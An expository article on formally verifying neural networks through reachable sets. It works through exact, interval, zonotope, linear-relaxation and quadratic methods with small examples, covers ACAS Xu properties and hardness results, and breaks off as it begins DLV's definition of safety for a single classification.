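# Verifying Neural Networks by Reachable Sets: DLV and Other Safety Verification Methods

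## The question: do all inputs in a set lead to safe outputs?

Neural network verification is the attempt to mathematically prove that a trained neural network gives an acceptable output for every input in a specified set. In testing, the more familiar alternative, engineers run the network on a collection of inputs and look at the results. Interest in proofs grew because people planned to use neural networks in cars and aircraft, where one wrong output can kill people, and because researchers discovered that networks with excellent test scores misclassify images after changes too small for a person to notice.

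*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016), one of the early papers in the current work, presented DLV (Deep Learning Verification), a University of Oxford tool that searches an image classifier for misclassifications one layer at a time. A few months later, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of networks with 300 hidden nodes, where earlier dedicated tools had handled 10 to 20. Stating the question behind both papers precisely requires a network, a set of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs.

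### The network

A feedforward network is a function f that consists of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another and passes it on. In the notation of Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, an n-layer network is the composition

f = fₙ ∘ … ∘ f₂ ∘ f₁,

and layer i computes

zᵢ = σᵢ(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ),

where z₀ is the input x and zₙ is the output y. Wᵢ is a matrix of weights, bᵢ a list of biases, and σᵢ the activation function. Training sets the weights and biases. Afterwards they stay fixed, and a verifier can read all of them.

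Without activation functions, the layers would collapse into a single linear map. The most common activation function in this field is ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(a) = max(0, a), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. A ReLU is active when it passes its value on and inactive when it outputs zero. If the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear apart from the constant terms, and linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints, for which fast algorithms exist) can answer questions about it. But different inputs can put the ReLUs in different states, and k ReLUs allow up to 2ᵏ combinations, which cause most of the difficulty of verification.

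Two networks small enough to work out by hand will serve as examples. The two-input example is

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ both in [−1, 1].

It has one hidden layer of two ReLUs and no biases, and its output layer adds the two results. At the input (0.5, −1) the ReLU on the sum receives −0.5 and is inactive, the ReLU on the difference receives 1.5, and so y = 1.5. The one-input example is

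f(x) = ReLU(x − 0.4) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(x − 0.6), with x in [0, 1].

The network's ReLUs become active at x = 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The output is zero up to x = 0.4, rises to 0.1 at x = 0.5 and falls back to zero at x = 0.6. Beyond that, the ReLUs' contributions cancel and the output stays at zero, so the graph is flat except for one small bump.

### The claim to prove

Let X be the input set, the set of all inputs about which somebody wants a guarantee, and Y the safe output set, the set of all outputs that count as acceptable. The verification problem is to decide whether

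x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y

holds for every x. What the claim means in practice depends entirely on the choice of X and Y.

For image classifiers the usual choice is local robustness: all inputs within a given distance of one input get the same class. A classifier outputs one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Take an image x₀ whose right class is i*, and a distance ε. The two sets are

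X = {x : ‖x − x₀‖ₚ ≤ ε},

Y = {y : yᵢ* > yⱼ for every other class j}.

The subscript p specifies how to measure distance. With p = ∞, every pixel may change by up to ε independently of the others. With p = 1, the sizes of the changes may total at most ε. Liu and colleagues note that these two choices are common because they lead to linear constraints.

The definition is still in use. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, start from it and deliberately weaken it. In their example, a network recognises a stop sign. The class it comes closest to confusing with "stop" is "no passing", which would be a fairly harmless mistake, while "60 kph" would be a dangerous one. So they let only a chosen subset of the pixels vary, and require only that the score for "stop" stay above the score for "60 kph". This makes the input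 set X smaller and the safe output set Y larger, so the claim is easier to prove but weaker.

The other standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had been storing its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB. Katz and colleagues worked with a prototype that replaces the table with 45 neural networks, which take up less than 3 MB in total. There is one network for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft and an intruder lose vertical separation. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total and takes five inputs: the distance ρ to the intruder, the angle θ to the intruder, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds v_own and v_int of the two aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong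 turn to either side. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked, φ₃, concerns an intruder directly ahead that is flying towards the aircraft. The network must not advise "clear of conflict". In feet, radians and feet per second,

X = {(ρ, θ, ψ, v_own, v_int) : 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, 3.10 ≤ ψ ≤ 3.141592, 980 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200, 960 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200},

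Y = {y : at least one turn has a lower score than "clear of conflict"}.

(The upper limits on ψ and the speeds are the upper ends of the networks' operating range.) The set X is a block of physical situations, specified without a reference image or a small ε. An aviation engineer can read this specification and disagree with it.

### The same question about outputs

The reachable set is the set of all outputs that the network produces from inputs in X:

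R = {f(x) : x ∈ X}.

Every input in X leads to a safe output exactly when R lies inside Y. If f(x) is in Y for every x in X, then R lies inside Y, because each member of R is f(x) for some x in X. Conversely, if R lies inside Y, then f(x) is in Y for every x in X, because f(x) belongs to R.

This is logically trivial, but it helps because it replaces infinitely many questions about single inputs with one question about where a geometric object lies, and because that object need not be known exactly. Suppose we have an over-approximation of R, a simpler set that contains all of R and possibly more. If the over-approximation lies inside Y, so does R, which proves safety. If part of it lies outside Y, we can't yet conclude anything, since the network may never produce the outputs in that part.

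### Why checking points does not settle it

A counterexample is an input in X whose output lies outside Y. A single counterexample refutes the claim, and anyone can confirm it by running the network once. Testing cannot prove the claim when X contains infinitely many points, as it normally does, because tests check only finitely many and any untested point could still be a counterexample.

Digital images have whole-number pixel values, so a set of them is finite, but it can still be far too large to test every image. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection for such experiments, has 28 × 28 pixels. If each pixel can go up or down by one grey level or stay the same, the number of possible images is 3⁷⁸⁴, which has 375 digits.

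Adversarial examples give reason to doubt that failures are common enough for a large sample of tests to reveal them. These are inputs that differ slightly, often imperceptibly, from a correctly classified input but are assigned a different class. Huang and colleagues print photographs of cars that a highly trained network classified correctly, next to barely altered copies that it classified as a bird, a frog, an airplane and a horse. A network can evidently score well on tests and still fail on inputs very close to the tested images. Katz and colleagues draw the same conclusion about an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Earlier certification work had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues call this insufficient for ruling out faults in a continuous network.

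A plain test checks only the network's outputs for the inputs tested. The weights determine the outputs for all other inputs too, so a verifier can analyze the weights to draw conclusions about inputs between the tested points.

### What a verifier may answer

A verifier takes f, X and Y and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". Liu and colleagues define three qualities for judging it. It is sound if it answers "holds" only when the property holds. It is complete if it never answers "unknown", and answers "violated" only when the property is violated. It is terminating if it always finishes in finitely many steps. A verifier with all three qualities always gives the right answer.

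Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A program that always answers "unknown" or always answers "violated" is sound, because soundness rules out only a false "holds", the error that could put an unsafe network into an aircraft. A sound verifier that reports "violated" whenever its over-approximation extends outside Y will raise false alarms, so it is incomplete.

Other authors use "soundness" and "completeness" differently. For Katz and colleagues, soundness covers both answers, and completeness means that some sequence of steps always leads to an answer. Huang and colleagues apply the words to how DLV carries its analysis from one layer to the next. A claim that a tool is "sound and complete" therefore means little without the definitions behind it.

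The ACAS Xu experiments produced every kind of outcome. Property φ₃ held on all 42 networks to which it applied, after about eight hours of computation in total. Property φ₈ says that, for a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left", the network must answer "weak left" again or "clear of conflict". Reluplex found a counterexample, which confirmed a discrepancy that had already shown up in simulations, and the developers meant to retrain the network. Property φ₇ says that one particular network never advises a strong turn, over its entire input range, and there Reluplex ran out of time. It is a complete algorithm, but completeness promises an answer eventually, with no deadline. (The "holds" verdicts carry a small reservation too: the program computes with rounded numbers, and Katz and colleagues say that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee soundness.)

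They also checked local robustness around five arbitrary inputs of one network. Around one of these, Reluplex found counterexamples at distance 0.05 and proved that there were none within 0.025, so the nearest input with different advice is between those distances. Computing time rises steeply with the size of X. For another input, the proof took 6 seconds at distance 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1.

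### How hard the problem is

Katz and colleagues also proved, in an appendix, that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows as a polynomial of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves any of them quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

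The theorem concerns whether, given a network and linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, some input satisfies the input constraints and produces an output that satisfies the output constraints. If the input constraints describe X and the output constraints describe the outputs outside Y, such an input is a counterexample. For φ₃, the unsafe outputs are those where the score for "clear of conflict" is less than or equal to the score of every turn, which can be written as a list of linear constraints. Local robustness requires a separate check for each rival class, so a classifier with ten classes needs nine.

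The claim that all inputs are safe is the negation of the claim that some input is unsafe, so it belongs to coNP, the class of problems whose complement is in NP. This makes it no easier to decide, since *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) points out that a coNP-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. The difference between NP and coNP does explain an asymmetry that users of verifiers notice. A "violated" verdict comes with a short certificate, the counterexample, but nobody knows a certificate for "holds" that is always short.

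The proof of hardness translates a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether some assignment makes all clauses true at once. Write true as 1 and false as 0. Then 1 − x computes "not x", and

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

computes "q₁ or q₂ or q₃": it is 0 if all three are 0 and exactly 1 otherwise, however many of them are 1. An output node adds up the values of the m clauses. Some input makes this sum equal to m if and only if the formula has a solution. Anyone who could always verify networks quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

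There is a gap in this sketch, because network inputs can take any value between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues added a small piece of network that was supposed to exclude the values in between. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, showed that it excludes nothing. Their replacement is

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which equals zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, so that requiring it to be zero forces the input to be a proper truth value. They found a second flaw in the argument that the problem lies in NP. It has one guess an input and run the network on it, but does not show that an input of manageable length always suffices. Sälzer and Lange guess the state of every ReLU instead and leave the rest to linear programming. With both repairs the theorem stands.

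The problem also remains hard for severely restricted networks. Sälzer and Lange prove hardness for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. Limiting the number of inputs does not make the problem easy if the network may be deep. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that it is NP-complete even for networks only four nodes wide with four inputs between 0 and 1. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that if the number of inputs d and the number of layers ℓ are both fixed, a verifier can list all the linear pieces of the function in polynomial time, roughly n^((ℓ−1)d) for n nodes per layer. They also prove that no verifier can do essentially better in general, under the standard assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time.

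For an ACAS Xu network, with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, that formula gives about 10⁵¹ pieces. Yet Reluplex used only 52,080 case splits to prove φ₃ on 42 networks, an average of 1,240 per network. NP-completeness describes the worst case over all networks, and the networks people want to verify may be much easier. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, likewise describes Reluplex as exponential in the worst case but promising in experiments.

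The worst cases are hard even without exactly aligned weights, which training might never produce. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, showed this by adding random noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.0005, to every weight and bias. The construction again turns a formula into a network, this time so that the margin between safe and unsafe grows with the number of clauses m. The noise then changes the right answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). It follows that no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time on average over the noise for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP quickly. Soltanalian expressly does not claim that typical trained networks resemble these worst cases.

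The theorem also does not rule out verifiers that may answer "unknown". A sound but incomplete method can run in polynomial time on every network by enclosing the reachable set instead of computing it exactly. But there is no general guarantee of how tight a quick enclosure will be, because Froese and colleagues prove that even approximating the largest output of a ReLU network to within any constant factor is NP-hard.

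## Computing a reachable set, exactly and approximately

In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), Pulina and Tacchella tried to prove that the outputs of a very small network stay within a safe range. They replaced the network with a simplified ("abstract") one, consisting of linear constraints joined by "and", "or" and "not", and gave this to a constraint solver. They showed that if the abstract network is safe, so is the real one. But the solver may also find a spurious counterexample, an input that makes the abstract network misbehave while the real network handles it correctly. Each time this happened, Pulina and Tacchella refined the abstraction and tried again.

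Most later methods make the same trade-off by replacing something that is hard to compute with something simpler that encloses it. They differ in what they replace and how tightly the replacement fits.

### One layer at a time

Liu and colleagues describe the methods that compute reachable sets as variations on a single loop. Start with Z₀ = X. For each layer i, push the set through the linear map and then through the activation function:

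Ẑᵢ = {Wᵢz + bᵢ : z ∈ Zᵢ₋₁},

Zᵢ = {σᵢ(ẑ) : ẑ ∈ Ẑᵢ}.

After the last layer, Zₙ is the reachable set R, and the verifier tests whether R lies inside Y. The linear map is easy to handle because it can rotate, stretch, flatten and shift a set but keeps straight edges straight. The activation function bends the set, and the methods differ mainly in how they handle this.

The steps need not be exact. If each layer's computed set contains every value that layer can produce from the previous set, the final set contains all of R and is therefore an over-approximation of it. Extra values accumulate from layer to layer, but they don't make the proof unsound. Omitting a reachable value at any layer can make it unsound, because the final set may then miss an unsafe output.

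The final test is usually simple. For example, if Y is the set of outputs with y ≤ 3.5, the verifier finds the largest y in the computed set and compares it with 3.5.

In the two-input example, the two hidden values before activation are a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂. This linear map sends the corners of the input square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), to (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2), so the square becomes the diamond |a| + |b| ≤ 2.

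### The exact set

Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU*, compute R exactly. Liu and colleagues call this method ExactReach. It works with polytopes, which are sets of points z that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities Cz ≤ d. In two dimensions, these are convex polygons.

Suppose a polytope has passed through the linear map of a layer with k ReLUs, and is now {ẑ : Ĉẑ ≤ d̂}. Choose one activation pattern, meaning one choice of which ReLUs are active. Let P be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active ReLU and a 0 for each inactive one. A point ẑ has this pattern if its entries are at least zero where the ReLU is active and at most zero where it is inactive, or in matrix form (I − 2P)ẑ ≤ 0. These are more linear inequalities, so the part of the polytope with this pattern is a polytope too (possibly an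 empty one). On that part, ReLU does nothing except multiply by P, and a linear map takes polytopes to polytopes. The pattern therefore contributes the polytope

O_P = {Pẑ : Ĉẑ ≤ d̂ and (I − 2P)ẑ ≤ 0},

and the output of the layer is the union of these pieces over all 2ᵏ patterns. If several polytopes enter the layer, the method treats each of them this way. A union of polytopes goes in and a union of polytopes comes out, however many layers there are.

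The two-input example has four patterns, one for each quadrant of the (a, b) plane:

- Where both ReLUs are active, the diamond contributes the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and ReLU leaves it unchanged.
- Where only the ReLU on a is active, b becomes zero, and that quarter of the diamond collapses onto the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0).
- Where only the ReLU on b is active, the quarter collapses onto the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2).
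- Where neither is active, everything lands on (0, 0).

The segments and the point (0, 0) lie in the triangle, so the exact hidden set is the triangle. The output is the sum of the two coordinates, and its exact range is [0, 2]. The network outputs 0 at x = (−1, 0) and 2 at x = (1, 0).

The union is rarely a single polytope. For example, with one input x in [−1, 1] and two neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), at most one neuron is positive at a time, so the hidden set is an L made of two segments that meet at the origin. A polytope that contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) also contains their midpoint (0.5, 0.5), which the two neurons never produce. An exact method therefore has to keep both segments, and every later layer may split each of them again.

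The number of polytopes can grow exponentially because a layer of k ReLUs can split each polytope into as many as 2ᵏ, so L such layers can produce up to 2^(kL). Xiang and colleagues tried the method on a network with random weights, three inputs and seven hidden layers of seven ReLUs, for which the formula allows 2⁴⁹ polytopes, about 563 trillion. The computation produced 20 after the first layer and 1,250 at the end, because most on/off patterns of the ReLUs never occur. In the first layer, for example, the seven ReLUs switch on or off at seven planes in the three-dimensional input space, which divide it into at most 64 parts, compared with the 128 patterns that the formula counts.

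Even so, this network of 49 ReLUs took 1,238 seconds on a laptop-class processor, or 705 seconds using all four cores. Because the method is exact, it is sound and complete in the sense of Liu and colleagues. But it works only with piecewise linear activation functions, and the computation it requires makes it unattractive for large networks.

### Intervals, and splitting the input into cells

Interval arithmetic is the cheapest enclosure. It keeps only a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each neuron. To push these through a linear map, split the weight matrix W into its positive entries W⁺ and its negative entries W⁻, with zeros elsewhere. The bounds before activation are then

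l̂ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b,

û = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

The product of a weight and its input is smallest at the input's lower bound l if the weight is positive and at its upper bound u if the weight is negative, which is why l and u swap places for negative weights. If the activation function σ never decreases, as with ReLU, the bounds after activation are σ(l̂) and σ(û).

In the two-input example, a and b both lie in [−2, 2]. After ReLU, both hidden values lie in [0, 2], so the enclosure is the square [0, 2] × [0, 2] and the computed output range is [0, 4]. The interval for each hidden value is as narrow as possible, but the method discards the relationship between the two values. An output of 4 is impossible because it would require x₁ + x₂ = 2 and x₁ − x₂ = 2 at once, which gives x₁ = 2, and x₁ is at most 1 in the input set.

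One remedy is to apply the method to smaller input sets. *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) cuts the input set into small square cells, encloses the outputs of each cell separately and takes the union. Liu and colleagues call this method MaxSens, after the "maximum sensitivity" it computes, which is the most the output can change when the input moves by at most δ from the centre of the cell.

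MaxSens bounds that amount layer by layer. For each neuron, it computes the smallest and largest values before activation that the cell allows. Because the activation function never decreases, the neuron's output differs most from its value at the centre at one of these two extremes. The largest such difference in the layer becomes the radius of the box that enters the next layer. Using one radius for all neurons loses some precision, and Liu and colleagues show that a version with separate bounds for each neuron amounts to interval arithmetic in every cell. In the two-input example, interval arithmetic on cells with side s gives the upper bound 2 + s instead of 4.

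Xiang and colleagues tested the method on a model of a robot arm with two joints. The network took the two joint angles and predicted the position of the arm's end. They trained it on angles between 75° and 105° but wanted to guarantee safe outputs over the wider range of 60° to 120°. With cells of radius 0.05 (in radians), the enclosure extended beyond the safe output set, so the method returned "uncertain". They then ran 5,000 random simulations and found no unsafe output, but noted that this did not prove the network safe. With cells of radius 0.02, the whole enclosure lay inside the safe set, which gave them the guarantee.

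MaxSens accepts any non-decreasing activation function, including the smooth ones that ExactReach cannot process, and the number of boxes stays the same from layer to layer. However, the number of cells needed to cover the input set grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With n inputs, a box with sides of length 1 needs about (1/(2δ))ⁿ cells of radius δ. For δ = 0.1, that is 25 cells for two inputs, nearly ten million for ten inputs, and about 10⁵⁴⁸ for the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, if each pixel may take any value between black and white.

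### Zonotopes

A better-fitting shape can preserve connections between neurons without any splitting. A zonotope is a set of the form

z = c + r₁ε₁ + r₂ε₂ + … + rₘεₘ, with every εⱼ in [−1, 1].

The vector c is the centre, and the vectors rⱼ (the generators) specify how far and in which direction each εⱼ moves the point. Several coordinates may depend on the same εⱼ, so this form can keep dependencies between coordinates that intervals lose. Applying a linear map loses no precision, since it sends c to Wc + b and every rⱼ to Wrⱼ.

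AI2, an analyser that Gehr and colleagues introduced in 2018, made zonotopes popular for this purpose. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) repeats an example from the AI2 paper. Two neurons have the values

z₁ = 1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ and z₂ = 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃,

and the next layer computes 2z₁ − z₂. From the ranges alone, [0, 2] for z₁ and [1, 3] for z₂, interval arithmetic concludes that the result lies in [−3, 3]. Substituting the formulas gives 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃, which lies in [−2, 2]. The shared term ε₁ pushes z₁ and z₂ up together, so it partly cancels in the difference.

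ReLU is harder, because applying it to a zonotope generally does not produce another zonotope. Like ExactReach, AI2 divides the set by activation pattern and maps each part separately, but it then covers all the resulting parts with one new shape, an operation called a join. Each layer therefore takes in one shape and outputs one, which avoids the exponential growth. However, the new shape can include points outside the parts it covers, such as (0.5, 0.5) in the example with the L, and these extra points can make a proof fail. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) gives a small network for which the single zonotope after the join contains the point (1.2, 1.2), which violates the property to be proved. The proof succeeds when the verifier keeps two separate zonotopes instead.

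AI2 can also use general polytopes, where the join is the smallest convex set containing all the parts. In the two-input example, this would lose no precision, since the parts already form a triangle. In higher dimensions, though, these convex hulls take a lot of computation, and the original implementation used zonotopes.

DeepZ, a successor from the same group, skips the division into cases and encloses the activation function itself. Suppose a value a before activation lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0 the ReLU is always active and passes a on, and if u ≤ 0 its output is always zero, so in both cases the result is exact. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable, and DeepZ encloses its graph between two parallel lines of slope λ = u/(u − l):

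λa ≤ ReLU(a) ≤ λ(a − l).

The new value is λa plus something between 0 and −λl. A zonotope can express this with one new generator:

h = λa − (λl/2)(1 + ε_new).

In the two-input example l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so λ = ½. The inputs x₁ and x₂ already range over [−1, 1] and can play the role of the first two ε's:

h₁ = ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½ + ½ε₃,

h₂ = ½(x₁ − x₂) + ½ + ½ε₄,

y = h₁ + h₂ = x₁ + 1 + ½ε₃ + ½ε₄.

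The input x₂ has cancelled, as it should, and the range of y is [−1, 3]. The upper bound improves on the 4 from interval arithmetic, but the lower bound is worse than 0, even though a sum of two ReLUs cannot be negative. This happens because the lower of the two parallel lines is below zero wherever a is negative.

The zonotope for (h₁, h₂) is an octagon of area 7, while the square from interval arithmetic has area 4 and the true triangle has area 2. The octagon still gives a better upper bound than the square, because the bound depends on how far a set extends in the direction that the claim concerns, and the octagon excludes the corner (2, 2) that loosens the square's bound.

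### Linear relaxation and star sets

With three lines instead of two, the enclosure of an unstable ReLU becomes as tight as any convex enclosure of its graph can be:

h ≥ 0,

h ≥ a,

h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

Together, the inequalities define a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u) in the (a, h) plane, so this linear relaxation is called the triangle bound. Its area is half that of DeepZ's parallelogram. A verifier can combine these inequalities for all unstable ReLUs with the linear equations of the layers in one linear program and solve for the largest possible output.

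For the two-input example, the upper lines are h₁ ≤ ½(a + 2) and h₂ ≤ ½(b + 2). Adding them gives

y ≤ ½(a + b) + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The constraints h₁ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ 0 give y ≥ 0, so the range is [0, 3]. The enclosure of the hidden values is the square [0, 2] × [0, 2] without the corner where h₁ + h₂ > 3, which leaves a pentagon of area 3.5.

A set shape that can hold these inequalities is the star set. It has the form

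z = c + Gα, with Cα ≤ d.

The columns of G are generators, as in a zonotope, but α may range over any polytope instead of a box. Linear maps change only c and G, as they do for zonotopes, which is an advantage over storing a polytope as a list of inequalities. To map such a list, the implementation by Liu and colleagues finds all corners, maps them and then reconstructs the inequalities. A box in 20 dimensions already has more than a million corners. To apply the triangle bound, the verifier adds one variable to α for each unstable ReLU, along with the three inequalities that constrain it.

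Star sets also work for exact computation, in which the verifier splits the set at every unstable ReLU and adds the inequality for each case, a ≥ 0 or a ≤ 0, to that piece's constraints Cα ≤ d. If α starts as the network's input, it is still the input after the last layer, so the value of α for any unsafe point in the final set is an input that produces that point.

Linear programs with thousands of unstable neurons are slow to solve, so the best-known fast methods avoid them. DeepPoly and CROWN keep only one lower and one upper linear bound for each neuron. For an unstable ReLU, the upper bound is the top side of the triangle, and the lower bound is a line h ≥ αa, where the slope α is a number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the vector α in a star set. To bound an output from above, the method writes it as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. It replaces each neuron by its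 upper line where the weight is positive and by its lower line where the weight is negative, and repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain. The result is a linear function of the inputs, and computing its largest value over the input box takes one addition per input.

In the two-input example this again gives y ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3. The lower bound depends on the chosen slopes. With α = 0 for both neurons, y ≥ 0. With α = 1 for both, y ≥ a + b = 2x₁, which guarantees only that y ≥ −2. With α = ½ for both, the lower bound is −1, the same as DeepZ's. No slope is best for every network and every output, so α-CROWN, a later version, searches for the slopes that give the tightest bound.

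DeepPoly and CROWN also cover smooth activation functions, using different lines. Liu and colleagues remark that enclosing the activation function directly is more efficient than dividing a set and joining the parts, as AI2 does.

All of these relaxations handle one neuron at a time, which causes the remaining error in the example. The upper line for the first neuron lies 1 − a/2 above the true value of an active ReLU, and the upper line for the second lies 1 − b/2 above. The true maximum occurs along the edge of the diamond where a + b = 2, and there the two gaps add up to 1. To reduce this kind of error, Singh and colleagues added k-ReLU to ERAN, the toolbox that contains DeepZ and DeepPoly. k-ReLU encloses k neurons jointly, which takes more computation. A joint enclosure of both neurons over the diamond would give the exact bound, y ≤ 2.

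### What the bounds prove, and what they leave open

| Method | Enclosure of the hidden values | Output range | Proves y ≤ 3.5 | Proves y ≤ 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact computation | triangle, area 2 | [0, 2] | yes | yes |
| Intervals | square, area 4 | [0, 4] | no | no |
| Zonotope (DeepZ) | octagon, area 7 | [−1, 3] | yes | no |
| Linear relaxation (triangle bound) | pentagon, area 3.5 | [0, 3] | yes | no |

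Both claims in the table are true because the output never exceeds 2. Zonotopes and linear relaxation prove y ≤ 3.5 because their largest output is 3. None of the three approximations proves y ≤ 2.5, because each includes outputs between 2.5 and 3 that the network never produces.

For the false claim y ≤ 1.5, linear relaxation again gives an upper bound of 3. This exceeds both 1.5 and the 2.5 in the true claim, so the bound cannot distinguish the two claims. An over-approximation proves a claim when it lies inside Y, but extending outside Y does not refute the claim.

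Only an actual counterexample can establish a violation, but the relaxation can suggest where to look for one. In the example, the relaxation reaches its maximum of 3 at x = (1, 0), among other places, where it allows the hidden values (1.5, 1.5). The network's actual hidden values there are (1, 1), and its output is 2. This input therefore disproves y ≤ 1.5, but for y ≤ 2.5 it is a spurious counterexample of the kind Pulina and Tacchella encountered.

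MaxSens follows this rule. It runs the network at the centre of every cell and returns "unsafe" only if one of these outputs is unsafe. If they are all safe but the enclosure extends outside Y, it returns "uncertain". In one of Xiang and colleagues' examples, it returned "uncertain" with 15 cells and "safe" with 60 for the same network, so the first result was not evidence of a fault. The usual next step after an "uncertain" result is to split the problem into smaller parts and bound each one again.

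### Tighter bounds from quadratic constraints

The error also shrinks if the enclosure need not consist of straight lines. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe activation functions by quadratic inequalities. For ReLU, three constraints (already known from earlier work) suffice:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, and h(a − h) ≥ 0.

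The first two constraints make h(a − h) at most zero, so the third forces it to equal zero. Then h is either 0 or a, and since h must be at least as large as both, it is the larger of the two. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU graph exactly, without relaxing it to a triangle.

The two-input example shows what this buys. For each neuron the constraints give h² = ah, so h₁² + h₂² = (x₁ + x₂)h₁ + (x₁ − x₂)h₂. Write y for h₁ + h₂ and d for h₁ − h₂. Rearranging the equation gives

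(y − x₁)² + (d − x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² ≤ 2.

So y exceeds x₁ by at most √2, and y ≤ 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41. This proves y ≤ 2.5, which intervals, zonotopes and the triangle bound could not prove.

In a larger network, the verifier searches for such an argument automatically. It looks for non-negative numbers to multiply the constraints by, so that the sum of the results implies the desired bound. This search is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve reliably but far more slowly than linear programs. The constraints describe each ReLU exactly, but the bound is generally still not exact, because a weighted sum of constraints on separate neurons misses some relations between them. Khalife and colleagues tighten the bound by adding constraints that link blocks of up to ten neurons and by using better bounds on the hidden-layer values.

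They tested this on the ACAS Xu networks from the previous section, over the input set of property φ₁. For the score of "clear of conflict", their tightest variant gave an output interval 93 units wide on average. The average width was 332 for NNV, a tool that uses star sets, 373 for α-CROWN, and 5,242 for CORA, which uses zonotopes. Each of the tightest variant's bounds took about 258 seconds of solver time, not counting the work on the hidden layers, while α-CROWN needed about 3 seconds for a whole network.

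Smooth activation functions such as tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, have no exact quadratic description. Khalife and colleagues generate candidate inequalities from sample points on and off the curve, then prove each one over the whole range from −20 to 20 before using it, so the enclosure remains sound. On 2,700 networks with random weights, covering 27 architectures, NNV's intervals were on average 36 to 104 per cent wider than the quadratic method's, and CORA's were 10 to 36 per cent wider, depending on the architecture. α-CROWN's intervals were about 8 per cent narrower on average with 16 neurons per layer, but wider in every case with 64, by up to 27 per cent. For the largest architecture, the quadratic method took 378 seconds per network and α-CROWN took 22, though on different hardware.

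Tests on networks with random weights may overstate the method's advantage. On the one trained tanh network in the paper, an aircraft controller with 27 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the method's bounds were only 1.2 per cent tighter than α-CROWN's and took 28.5 seconds to compute, compared with 3.6 for α-CROWN. The computation does not account for rounding errors in the solver, which Khalife and colleagues leave to future work.

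The method may be more practical as a supplement to faster ones. When α-CROWN was given the method's bounds on the hidden neurons of the ACAS Xu networks, its output intervals shrank by about a third.

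## How DLV defines the safety of a single classification

The methods in the previous section handle the infinitely many points of an input set by enclosing all the outputs the network can produce from them. DLV instead runs the network on finitely many points and relies on a theorem to extend the results to the rest. This is close to testing, and most of the theory consists of the conditions under which it amounts to a proof.

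### A region in which a human sees one class

For ACAS Xu, an engineer can write down which advisories are acceptable in which situations, but image classification has no such specification. Huang and colleagues say that a classifier would ideally give every image the label a human would, but nobody can write human perception down as a formula. DLV therefore uses a narrower requirement. The user chooses a region of images so close to one image x that a human would put them all in the same class, and the network should do the same.

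DLV asks the same question about hidden layers. Write αₖ(x) for the activation of x in layer k, meaning the list of values that the neurons of that layer take when x is the input. Layer 0 is the input layer, so α₀(x) = x. A region ηₖ is a set of such lists that contains αₖ(x). Any list β in layer k determines the values in all later layers and therefore a class, c(β). Definition 1, general safety, says that the network N is safe for x and ηₖ, in symbols N, ηₖ ⊨ x, if

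c(β) = c(αₖ(x)) for every β in ηₖ.

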